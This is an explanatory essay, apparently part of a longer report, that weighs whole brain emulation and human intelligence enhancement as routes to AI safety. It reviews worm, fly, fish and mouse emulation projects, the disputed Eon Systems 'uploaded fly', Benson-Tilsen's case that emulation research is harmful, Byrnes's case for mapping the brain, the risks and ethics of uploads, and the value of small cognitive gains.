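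tsvibt adds that testing would be extremely expensive. To find out whether the whole process works, researchers have to complete nearly all of it, and when they test a single part it is hard to know what the right result would be. He is especially concerned about the areas below the cortex, which do much to determine what a person wants. Their cells are more varied than those of the cortex, so they would be harder to model. A team could therefore get the researcher's intelligence roughly right before it had copied the motives that made the researcher worth trusting, and the next section considers that danger.

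### Worms, fish and mice

Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and most of their results so far come from very small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About 50% |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; corrections continue | About 80% |
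| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre | About 1 million (1%) |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples |

The large recordings mostly track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They usually take 1 to 30 measurements a second, too few to catch every pulse.

Sceptics usually cite the worm first. Scientists published its wiring in 1986, and in 2011 volunteers started OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal, but no model can yet do everything a worm can. One of the best, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in great detail and controls a simulated body with 96 muscles. It can follow a zigzag path towards food, but it cannot learn. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the animals' brain activity for up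 to about 20 seconds. Predicting it for roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Thiergart acknowledged in the dialogue that the worm had taken longer than experts predicted, but pointed out that few people had worked on it, and with little money. Worms are also hard to model because most of their neurons use smoothly varying signals instead of the sharp pulses common in larger animals, and they depend heavily on chemicals that spread between cells. As many as 40 to 50% of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so a model that combines data from many worms is not a copy of any of them. An upload of a researcher would have to capture such individual differences.

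Larger brains may be easier to upload in one respect. A commenter on a 2026 post about fly research argued that each neuron in a tiny brain has its own job, while a big brain has many interchangeable neurons and can tolerate mistakes. The reply was that brains tolerate mistakes only if the errors are independent. Many of the errors will cancel out if a model gets every neuron slightly wrong in a different way, but not if it leaves out one kind of receptor everywhere. About 100 micrograms of LSD, most of which never reaches the brain, can transform a person's experience by acting on a few kinds of receptor.

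Fish offer the best chance of studying structure and activity in the same vertebrate. For a 2025 project called ZAPBench, Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other stimuli. They then imaged the same fish's brain to map its wiring. Models trained on the recording can predict the next few moments of activity but are less accurate further ahead. Training one model on two other fish first did not help. Once the wiring map is complete, researchers can test whether it improves the predictions. The result would be direct evidence about the step that davidad's plan most depends on.

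A similar project in mice covers much less of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had recorded the activity of many of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain.

Simulations can already be much larger than the maps. In November 2025, the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, and several Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Fugaku took about half a minute to simulate one second of brain activity. The team generated the connections from data about typical mice, so the simulation tested the computing but did not emulate any particular mouse.

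### The "uploaded" fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, made the boldest claim so far in March 2026. It released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and began to eat, beside a display of its brain activity. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." He also called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

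The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The team combined existing models of a fly's brain, visual system and body in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, runs for 15 milliseconds.
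3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the body for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

The main scientific component is the brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering, owns shares in the company, and co-authored the 2025 report. His team used the fly's wiring and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and treated the neurons as otherwise alike. The model still predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, which is good evidence that wiring alone contains a lot of information about behaviour. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces Eon's announcement,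 which credited the 2024 model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy. That figure does not mean the model reproduced 95% of what a fly does.

The video added less evidence than it seemed to. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), a detailed critique, points out that the brain model does not compute how to move the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon's model includes none of them. The controllers that move the model's body would produce fly-like movement with almost any brain attached. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

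Eon Systems concedes many of these points. It set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. It called the visual activity on the screen "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. The model also largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington illustrated the criticism in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected the worm's 302-neuron wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body. They kept the worm network fixed and trained artificial networks to translate between it and the body, rewarding movement that resembled a real fly's. The virtual fly learned to walk, but a worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for using them. The trained networks must have supplied most of the skill.

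The comparison with Eon's fly is imperfect. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its components, but Eon's account describes links set by hand and controllers that learned by imitation. Peer reviewers supported Brunton's warning but criticised her experiment because her team had not checked whether a random network would do as well, and because the worm's natural crawling rhythm might have helped with walking.

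Eon could answer its critics with a similar check, by shuffling the connections in the virtual fly's brain to see whether feeding and grooming break down. If the fly behaved just as well, the wiring would not be responsible. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, asks the field to agree on what would count as success before the next announcement.

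A newer map supplies some of the missing parts. It covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. By September 2026, hobbyists had connected it to video games, including the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind such demonstrations and found that most did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on one song and could not play others.

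A memory test would be harder to pass by accident. Researchers could train one fly to avoid a smell that flies normally like, leave another untrained, and scan both brains. The model of the trained fly should then avoid the smell and the other should not, even if neither program includes a label saying which fly it came from. No team appears to have published such a result for any animal, and an upload of a researcher would have to preserve decades of learning.

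## Is research on brain emulation dangerous?

Uploading appeals to the pessimists because a faithful copy of a person would start with human motives. According to the Foresight Institute's *Neurotech workshops reports*, shorter AGI forecasts have led some people to ask whether researchers could speed up emulation enough to create software derived from human brains before unaligned AGI exists. But scientists who learn enough about a brain to copy it may also learn how to build AGI without copying anyone.

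Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that research aimed at emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. Its builders could ignore memories, personality and anything else that a capable machine doesn't need, so they would probably succeed before anyone emulated a brain. He thought neuromorphic AI might be even more dangerous than AI designed from scratch, because people could assemble it from pieces they only partly understood.

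Even if emulation came first, someone would probably still build AGI later, and humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first. Uploads might cut this to 40% by helping people prepare, but their arrival might carry a 20% risk of its own. The total risk would then be 52%, slightly worse than without uploads. If AGI would otherwise be 95% likely to cause a catastrophe and uploads could cut that to 60%, the total would fall to 68%, even with the same 20% risk from uploads. Bostrom concluded that only people who were quite pessimistic about AI should want emulation first, and the writers who now hope for uploads are that pessimistic.

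Salamon and her MIRI colleague Luke Muehlhauser had already written up discussions of the question from a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) cites their report as an example of the traditional view among people worried about AI that emulation before AGI would be desirable but unrealistic.

### The case against half-finished emulations

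In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), Benson-Tilsen turns the old worry into an argument against the whole field. It has four steps:

1. A finished emulation would help greatly. An uploaded person could improve their own mind and then find a way to prevent AGI from killing everyone.
2. Researchers can't reach a whole brain emulation without first becoming able to make partial ones, which reproduce some of the brain's useful workings but not a person.
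3. AI developers will take whatever they can use from the partial emulations.
4. Faster progress in AI makes extinction more likely, so an emulation project that stalls part of the way does harm.

He puts the harmful range at between 5% and 95% of the problem. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they cover nearly everything short of completion. His definition of a partial emulation is also broad. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, and he uses the term for the tools and knowledge needed to make one.

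The conclusion depends on how likely a project is to finish. If a completed emulation did ten times as much good as a stalled project did harm, the research would be worthwhile on average with any chance of success above about 9%. Benson-Tilsen gives no such figures, but he thinks a project that makes much progress is far more likely to stall than to finish.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post, challenges the first step. It argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI systems and will probably never compete with them at intellectual work. In its view, emulations would matter mainly if a global moratorium on AI gave the technology time to mature and uploads then somehow made AGI much safer, both of which it considers unlikely. Its rough estimate implies that spending $100 million before AGI arrives would lower the risk of an existential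 catastrophe by about three in a million. The pessimists are campaigning for such a moratorium, so they may put more weight on that scenario. But if the post is right, emulation research loses most of its benefit, and Benson-Tilsen's conclusion becomes easier to reach.

His second step depends on neuroscience advancing unevenly. Fast electrical pulses are easier to record than changes in gene activity that take hours, and some parts of the brain are more uniform than others. He says a project could avoid partial emulations if its scanner produced no data for the first 95% of its development and then all of it at once, but he finds this very implausible.

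Some advocates have argued that emulation is closer to all-or-nothing than he allows. They say a simulated brain that works at all will have motives fairly close to the original's, so its builders will be less tempted to trade safety for speed. The virtual fly in the previous section is evidence against this, because much of its behaviour came from software its makers had added.

One commenter thought that a sensible project would start with flies, move on to mice and small primates, and learn what an accurate emulation requires long before attempting a human. The commenter was confident that an emulated mouse would not become a superintelligence, however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen was more worried about what other people would do with the emulated mouse, since a company could multiply its cortex many times over and train the result like any other AI system. The commenter also suggested that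 a chimpanzee emulation that somehow became superintelligent would probably have better values than a scaled-up language model. That suggestion is not very reassuring if a company copies only the chimpanzee's cortex and trains it to make money.

The same commenter pointed out that researchers can already read every number inside a language model, yet have learned little from this about how intelligence works. This is a good reason to doubt that a brain scan would reveal a theory of intelligence. But companies built language models without such a theory, and they might not need one to enlarge and train a piece of emulated cortex.

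### Filling the gaps with machine learning

An emulation project could try to shorten the dangerous middle stage by using machine learning wherever it lacked data. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would make the result more capable and less human.

Suppose researchers can copy the fast electrical behaviour of neurons but can't measure how synapses change over several hours. They could have a training program search for a learning rule that makes the emulation do well on tests. Many rules might work, and the search could easily settle on one that human brains don't use. The emulation might then behave like the original person for 30 seconds but become gradually more alien as it learned. Testing whether a program is useful is also much easier than testing whether it is human or good. And a project that succeeded this way would show AI companies how to turn brain data into a more powerful AI.

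*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses an extreme version of the idea, in which a large model would learn to predict recorded brain activity much as language models learn to predict words. Brain recordings contain more information than text does about the processes that cause behaviour, but some participants in the discussion feared that the model would match the recordings while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations.

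Another participant was more hopeful, because researchers could check whether the system's responses came from the same internal processes as a living brain's. Also, the simplest system that imitates a person in enough respects may be one that works as a person does. But the checks would require detailed recordings of a living human brain, which nobody can make.

### A secret project

If the danger comes from AI companies using partial results, a project might try to keep those results secret until it had a finished upload. Benson-Tilsen doubts this could work. A human emulation would be by far the most complex thing people had ever built, and the project would last for many years. Staff who left would take their knowledge with them. Even learning that a method works can help outsiders, because they then know which approach to try.

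A project could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, and destroy everything if the attempt failed. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this makes sense in theory, since a machine that recorded and simulated every atom would require no neuroscience. But no such machine exists, and proposals to make emulation feasible usually involve working out which details to omit. Also, a tool that could copy an entire brain could copy just a piece of cortex.

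He does name several circumstances that would weaken or reverse his conclusion:

- **Someone else has already found the dangerous algorithms.** If another group had worked out how the cortex learns but had not yet built a world-destroying AI, an emulation project would have few dangerous secrets left to reveal. It could then be worth racing to fill in the remaining human details, and a short project would be easier to keep secret.
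- **An upload that cannot learn is good enough.** A copy of only the brain's electrical structure might turn out to be both useful and fairly easy to make.
- **AI developers can't make much use of partial emulations.** He may have overestimated how easily they could do so.
- **Some of the research is safe.** Mapping the brain's connections, for example, might help alignment more than it helps AI capabilities.

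Only the first of these directly supports a crash programme, and it would be hard to act on. The company that found the algorithms might hide its success, and a rival could win the race only if it already had most of the necessary scans. He is sceptical about the second because he expects a person who lasts one minute to be about as useful as a current language model.

His opposition also depends on how much time he thinks is left before AGI. He told Byrnes that he thinks AGI is more likely to be over 20 years away than under 20, and assumed nobody agreed with him. Given that forecast, he would not shorten a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within a decade, though he apologised in case the numbers were a caricature. Someone who expects AGI in five years has less time to lose, but also has even less reason to expect an upload before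 AGI arrives.

### Does AI still have much to learn from brains?

The third step of the argument assumes that brains contain something AI developers still want. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far. He attributes this to how little neuroscientists have been able to extract from the brain, and he expects neuroscience to contribute more if they get close to a true emulation.

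Some investors are betting that he is right. His example is Flourish, a start-up that develops AI models inspired by the human brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) put the company's valuation at $2.5 billion and said that Bezos, Amazon's founder, had provided about a fifth of the round. Flourish wants to build models that need much less power than language models. The company says a data-centre graphics card takes about 30 times more energy than a human brain to process information. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists as hoping to discover the brain's "core algorithm", and says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

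Brains also learn from far less data than language models. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. This comparison may overstate the difference, since children may be born with some knowledge that evolved, but anyone who could copy the brain's method could clearly make money from it.

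The commenter who defended animal emulations, by contrast, thought the leaks hardly mattered, because AI companies were having "zero problems" improving their systems without them. On this view, the companies will build superintelligence anyway unless governments ban AI research, and under a ban they couldn't legally use what they learn from emulation.

Benson-Tilsen replied that a ban would be hardest to enforce against theoretical work and small experiments, where a new algorithm from the brain would be most useful. He also saw a contradiction in the commenter's position. People want uploads because they expect a human mind on a computer to do something that AI systems can't. If so, an emulation project will put that ability on a computer before a complete person is there to control it.

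The contradiction disappears if people value uploads for being trustworthy. An upload no cleverer than the best AI system could still be a better judge of whether that system was safe. But it could not outpace everyone else and end the danger, which is what Benson-Tilsen hopes for in his first step. If AI can reach superhuman ability without ideas from the brain, leaks will do little harm, but uploads will probably come too late. If AI stalls, there will be more time to finish an upload, but a leak will be more dangerous.

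### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Byrnes agrees that a project to create true human emulations would probably do harm. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, because he thinks it would reveal much more about what people want than about how they learn.

His argument relies on a theory that the cortex and a few other large brain areas run learning algorithms, which he considers the main source of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives, including hunger and the social instincts that he believes lead to friendship and morality. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, because if they understand the learning algorithms first, people will start building brain-like AGI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

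A map of connections should help mainly with the drives. The cortex has much the same structure throughout, so scientists can learn how it works from small samples, which they have already studied in great detail. A complete map of the cortex would mostly record what one animal had learned, just as the weights of a trained neural network record the results of training and not the training method. The hypothalamus and brainstem have a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with a peculiar job, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes estimates that researchers properly characterise about ten more of these a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it would not explain what each one does.

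Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the detailed maps of mammalian brains cover small pieces of cortex and leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociability. Developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which may improve a model's behaviour without changing its hidden goals. Byrnes, who had some part in creating the essay, says a White House document on funding priorities cited it.

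Benson-Tilsen's first objection is that a whole-brain map includes the cortex, so publishing it would probably make partial emulations easier to build. Human cortex might also contain useful features that mouse cortex lacks. His second objection is that research safe enough to publish probably avoids the hardest part of alignment. He thinks nobody can understand what values are without understanding what happens to them when a very intelligent mind changes itself, and that understanding this requires dangerous knowledge about how intelligence works.

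His last objection is to the track record of similar promises. Many AI safety researchers expected their work to help alignment much more than it sped up AI, and he thinks they were usually wrong and that their funders couldn't tell. He compares this to a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal somewhere but the buyer has no way to find it. He also thinks he and his colleagues probably shouldn't have published their own paper, years ago, on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

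Byrnes called this an overreaction. He argued that it repeats the mistake of people who ignore every warning of catastrophe because earlier ones were false, and that the only remedy is to examine each case. He also doubts that social pressure could hold back AI research for long, so he would accept a small risk of hastening AGI for a good chance of learning something important about alignment.

Byrnes has the better argument about the hypothalamus, since a map of that region alone would offer AI developers very little. It's less clear that such a map would help alignment much. Nobody has found the circuits behind compassion, and a drive that works in a human body and childhood might have a different effect in a machine. Timing is another weakness. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a complete human map in the 2030s, but by 2026 he was talking about a basic one in 2040,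 2050 or later. A smaller project that mapped only the deep structures could deliver most of what he wants sooner, and would avoid Benson-Tilsen's first objection.

### Would uploads arrive suddenly?

Before the current argument about leaks, people mostly debated what would happen if emulation succeeded. In *Bad Emulation Advance* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson observed that emulation requires fast computers, detailed scans and accurate models of brain cells, and that the outcome depends heavily on which comes last. If computers come last, the first uploads will be slow and expensive, and society will have warning. If the cell models come last, the scans and computers will already exist, and one team's breakthrough could produce a large population of uploads almost overnight.

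Carl Shulman and Sandberg made the same point more generally in 2010, arguing that the longer software lags behind hardware, the more copies people can run as soon as the software works.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow. They also thought, less confidently, that it would be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, so that the first uploads would come from many different people. Most of the remaining danger depended on computer security. They tentatively favoured publishing the research openly, which would stop one group from gaining a monopoly if owners could protect their computers from theft, but might make matters worse if attackers could easily steal computing time.

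Slow computers are no longer much of a safeguard. By the estimate in the previous section, a data centre with half a million leading AI chips could store about 50 to 140 uploads. Openness also goes against Benson-Tilsen's argument. He is concerned with AI systems that people could build from pieces of uploads, while Eckersley and Sandberg were mainly concerned with who would control the uploads.

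The advice to scan first has a similar problem. Scans reveal less about how the brain learns than cell models do, so scanning first should help AI developers less. But it would leave the cell models until last, the order Hanson considered most disruptive.

### What would an upload want?

An upload that thinks well may still have the wrong motives, which is the value drift that Benson-Tilsen's overview warned about. On Byrnes's theory, this would happen if scientists learned to model the cortex before they understood the hypothalamus and brainstem.

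Some medical evidence suggests that a small chemical difference can do this. Dopamine agonists relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by imitating a single signalling chemical. In a 2010 study of more than 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17% of those who took these drugs and 7% of those who did not. The affected patients could still reason and remember who they were. An early upload might have errors in dozens of signalling systems at once.

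Byrnes suggests that researchers might run a faulty upload for about a minute, ask it what feels different, and use the answer to correct the model. This could catch pain, panic or a missing emotion. It would be less likely to catch a change that the upload didn't notice or had a reason to hide.

Benson-Tilsen wants the upload to become much more intelligent, so even a perfect copy would have to change itself. Each change could affect its values, and the altered upload might approve of the result. If each change had a 1% chance of causing a harmful shift that nobody detected, the chance of at least one such shift after 100 changes would be about 63%. Unlike a living person, an upload could keep an unaltered copy of itself to inspect each new version, which would give it some protection. But the unaltered copy would find this harder as the new versions became more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen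 calls the process pretty risky, but thinks that people could probably do it well with safeguards.

The upload's circumstances could change its values too. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would wait almost 17 hours for a reply that took a living colleague one minute. It would probably need other uploads for company, and a small group whose members spoke mainly to each other might drift from everyone else's values. It would also be under enormous pressure and have a simulated body and surroundings.

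Power might corrupt even an upload that stayed sane. Another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay argued that he understated this danger, because people are not perfectly aligned with one another and very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. The most enhanced uploads would have a greater advantage over ordinary people than any ruling class has had.

Copying could concentrate power further. Shulman argued in a 2010 paper that competition would favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for one another, which he called superorganisms. Such a group could cooperate better than any government or company, which might help solve global problems but might also let it override everyone else's values. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that uploads do not die or age, so their values could last very long. In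 the worst case, they could maintain a permanent dictatorship. The organisation is unsure whether anyone should speed up the technology, partly because uploads might be easier to understand than other kinds of human-level AI.

Benson-Tilsen accepts all these risks because he thinks AGI would be worse. That is consistent for someone who expects AGI to kill everyone by default, but a person who puts that risk at 5% would have good reason to fear the uploads more.

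### What would people owe an upload?

Most ways to make an upload safer involve treating it as equipment. Its makers would want to confine it, read its thoughts, reset it when it behaved badly, and compare hundreds of altered copies. Doing this to a living researcher would be deeply wrong. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that safety and ethical treatment conflict in this way for any AI system that deserves moral consideration, and that it would be extremely hard to keep control of such systems without mistreating them. Not creating them would avoid both problems, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this option will remain realistic for long.

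Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, researchers assume for now that an emulation has the same mental properties as the brain it came from. They would then have to protect an emulated mouse from pain as they would a living one, perhaps by simulating a painkiller. *The problem of artificial suffering* summarises a stricter proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who fears an explosion of suffering in conscious machines. In 2021 he called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. The ban would cover human uploading and probably some work on animals.

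Consent would solve part of the problem, since a researcher could agree before the scan to confinement, monitoring and experiments. But the upload, not the researcher, would experience them, and it might change its mind almost immediately. If its makers had promised to stop whenever it asked, they would have to decide whether a damaged copy was competent to ask. They would also have to decide whether stopping meant pausing it, deleting it, or leaving it to run undisturbed on thousands of expensive chips.

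## Are small gains in intelligence worth pursuing?

Drugs and training courses are much cheaper than uploading, and people can try them now. The evidence so far suggests they do little to improve people's ability to solve hard problems, so their importance for alignment depends on how much a small gain is worth.

In 2026, Benson-Tilsen explained why he mostly disagrees with starting with weak methods, which people often ask him about. Their argument is that weak methods should be easier to develop and so arrive sooner, and the people they helped could then work on something better. He roughly defined weak methods as those that add less than 1 SD of intelligence, medium ones as those that add 1 to 2.5 SD, and strong ones as those that add more.

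His main reason is that the benefits seem to rise faster than IQ does. He thinks going from 130 to 160 lets someone do far more additional good than going from 100 to 130, though he admits the claim needs a citation. If he is right, a fairly small chance of a strong method could be worth more than a good chance of a weak one.

Some evidence suggests that differences in ability still matter among very able people. In 2006 David Lubinski and Camilla Persson Benbow reported on adults who had scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test at about 13. The top quarter were about twice as likely as the bottom quarter to have earned a patent. This counts against the popular idea that extra intelligence stops helping scientists above some level. It doesn't show that the benefit keeps growing beyond 3 SD, where there is hardly anyone to study.

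### Why small effects disappoint

Most of the weak proposals Benson-Tilsen has seen improve something narrower than general intelligence, such as alertness, focus or mood. He doubts they would let anyone grasp a more complex idea than before or learn three times as fast, although people already differ that much in how fast they learn.

Small gains also tend not to add up. Two stimulants that act in similar ways soon reach a limit, beyond which a larger dose does harm. Many other treatments only correct a fault, so they don't help a brain that already works well. Benson-Tilsen strongly supports removing lead from drinking water, for example, but that gain is available only once. Treatments of very different kinds might combine better. A drug that sped up learning could help someone adapt to a brain implant, but researchers would have to develop both.

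Small gains are also hard to detect. A simple trial needs about 390 people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.2 SD, whereas about six per group would be enough for a gain of 2 SD. Amateur experimenters may also deceive themselves or exaggerate.

George3d6 reported gaining 13 IQ points in two weeks. In *Increasing IQ by 10 points is possible*, he considered selling his programme as a two-week retreat but accepted that most people should still suspect quackery. A 10-point gain would be larger than anything Benson-Tilsen thinks current methods achieve on average, but readers have no good way to tell a real one from the many false reports.

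Even a proven method might not spread. People think better when they sleep well, and most could do so without much trouble, yet a quarter or more of American adults sleep poorly. Benson-Tilsen suspects that 40 minutes of electrical stimulation a day would be about as inconvenient as putting the phone away and going to bed on time.

### Can a weak method become a strong one?

Benson-Tilsen also claims that most weak methods that truly raise general intelligence are early versions of strong ones. He thinks the main difficulty is finding out which changes to a brain make it more intelligent at all. Someone who has solved that problem can probably make larger changes too.

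His example is embryo selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score for intelligence, but the expected gain is usually below half an SD. If the score identifies helpful variants, a laboratory could use it to select much more strongly. A finding that extra blood flow made people slightly sharper would be less useful, because they could not keep increasing the flow and expect further gains.

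Embryo selection is an unusually favourable example, because thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence and nobody carries all the helpful ones. Schooling is a less favourable example, because it seems to raise IQ scores, but nobody has found a way to make it add 3 SD in more than a century of governments expanding it. A real effect probably grows only when a method can act on many parts of the problem. The claim is also partly a matter of definition, since Benson-Tilsen counts work on a weak method as strong HIA research if the method has a good prospect of growing. He acknowledges his idea of a weak method is muddled and may make some of his arguments circular.

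He also concedes that he has not researched weak methods thoroughly and could easily be wrong about them. Intelligence might depend on many separate features of the brain, each needing a slight adjustment, in which case a dozen small treatments could add up to a medium or strong one. He weakly suspects that some useful weak methods remain to be found, and would like to see a determined, well-organised search that published its results. A convincing weak method might also attract money to stronger ones and give people a hopeful alternative to AGI.

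His own programme has a disadvantage here too, because the first gains from embryo selection go to babies, whereas the first small gains from an adult method could go straight to the researchers developing it. His call for proposals, *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (posted as TsviBT, 2026), includes general work on how brains produce intelligence, which could help with both weak and strong methods.

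### A small gain for ten million scientists

The best-known argument for small gains predates this dispute. In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, Bostrom (2008) imagined a cheap, completely safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1%. Nobody would notice the difference in a single person, but he calculated that giving the drug to all of the world's 10 million scientists would speed up science about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. Even Einstein or Darwin at their best could not contribute that much in a year, so he thought society should spend far more on enhancement research.

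The calculation assumes that a 1% improvement in thinking produces 1% more science, and that small contributions add up. The estimated gain is also large mainly because there are so many scientists. A field with 300 researchers would gain the equivalent of only three more. AI companies could also give their own staff the same drug.

Benson-Tilsen uses similar arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. If five people could work full time on strong amplification, he would not want one of them to spend the time persuading the other four to take piracetam, a drug sold as a cognitive enhancer. To make up for the lost work, the drug would have to make each of the four 25% more productive. With 15 people already working on strong methods, a sixteenth would need to make them only about 7% more productive, and he thinks that person should perhaps work on weak methods. For Bostrom's 10 million scientists,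 the required improvement is one part in 10 million.

To add as much as one more alignment researcher would, a person would have to make 300 alignment researchers a third of 1% more productive. That is a small gain for a method known to work, but the person would first have to find one.

Small gains might also be worth more than Bostrom's sum suggests, because people depend on one another. One advocate of neurotechnology argued on LessWrong that slight improvements across a population would compound, since people would coordinate better and make saner decisions. *Smarter humans, not artificial intellegence*, a forum post, suggests that a country's wealth may depend more on its average intelligence than on that of particular individuals.

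Experiments offer some support for the idea that more intelligent groups cooperate more. In 2019 Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos split people into two groups by their scores on an intelligence test. People then played a repeated game with others in their group, in which both players did well if they cooperated but each was tempted to cheat. The groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose in the higher-scoring group until it was almost universal, and fell in the other. The gap between the groups was much larger than any known drug could produce, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a gain of 3 IQ points would help. Better cooperation could also help the people building AGI.

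Another hope is that small gains in intelligence would lead to larger ones. A commenter on the overview by tsvibt (Benson-Tilsen) argued that "We don't need 7SDs to get 7SDs". If the average person became 2 SD smarter, many more people could work on enhancement and find the next improvement. Benson-Tilsen replied that most easy ways to raise the average take a generation. Even an adult who became 2 SD smarter overnight might need about ten years to master a new field. He thought humanity had between zero and three generations before AGI killed everyone, which leaves time for very few rounds of enhancement.

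### What a shift of 3 IQ points would do

A small rise in the average has a surprisingly large effect on the number of exceptional people. As an illustration, suppose that something raised the intelligence of all eight billion people by 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points, and that scores followed the normal curve exactly. The share of people above 4 SD would rise from 3.2 to 7.2 per 100,000. The expected numbers would change like this:

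| Level on the original scale | Expected number before | Expected number after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 SD (IQ 160) | 253,000 | 579,000 | 2.3 times |
| Above 6 SD (IQ 190) | 8 | 27 | 3.4 times |
| Above 7 SD (IQ 205) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.1 times |

The proportional increase is greatest at the highest scores, but the expected number of people there is close to zero to begin with. An expected number of 0.04 means roughly a 4% chance that at least one such person exists. Real scores may also depart from the normal curve this far from the average, so the last two rows are less reliable than the first.

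Benson-Tilsen also compared a weak method that gives 0.5 SD to a random 10% of the population with a strong method that gives 3 SD to only 1%. The weak method would produce about 1.6 times as many people above IQ 160 as there are now, and the strong one about 50 times as many. He concluded that, very roughly, a weak method needs 100 times as many users to have the same effect on the number of highly intelligent people. The difference is far greater above 7 SD, the level he is aiming for. On the same assumptions, the expected number of people above that level would be about 0.04 with the weak method and about 2,500 with the strong one.

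These multiples describe a change in the whole world's population, where hundreds of thousands of people just below 4 SD cross that line together. They don't apply to a drug that only a few hundred researchers take. Suppose 300 researchers take it, all of them already above 3 SD, with scores that follow the top of the normal curve. About seven would start above 4 SD, and about 16 would be above it afterwards. The chance that any of them would end up above 7 SD is around one in a million.

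Crossing the line would not transform the nine extra people either, since someone who goes from 159 to 162 gains the same 3 points as everyone else. The drug in this example raises intelligence itself, whereas the stimulants improved people's scores on simple laboratory tasks by about 0.2 SD.

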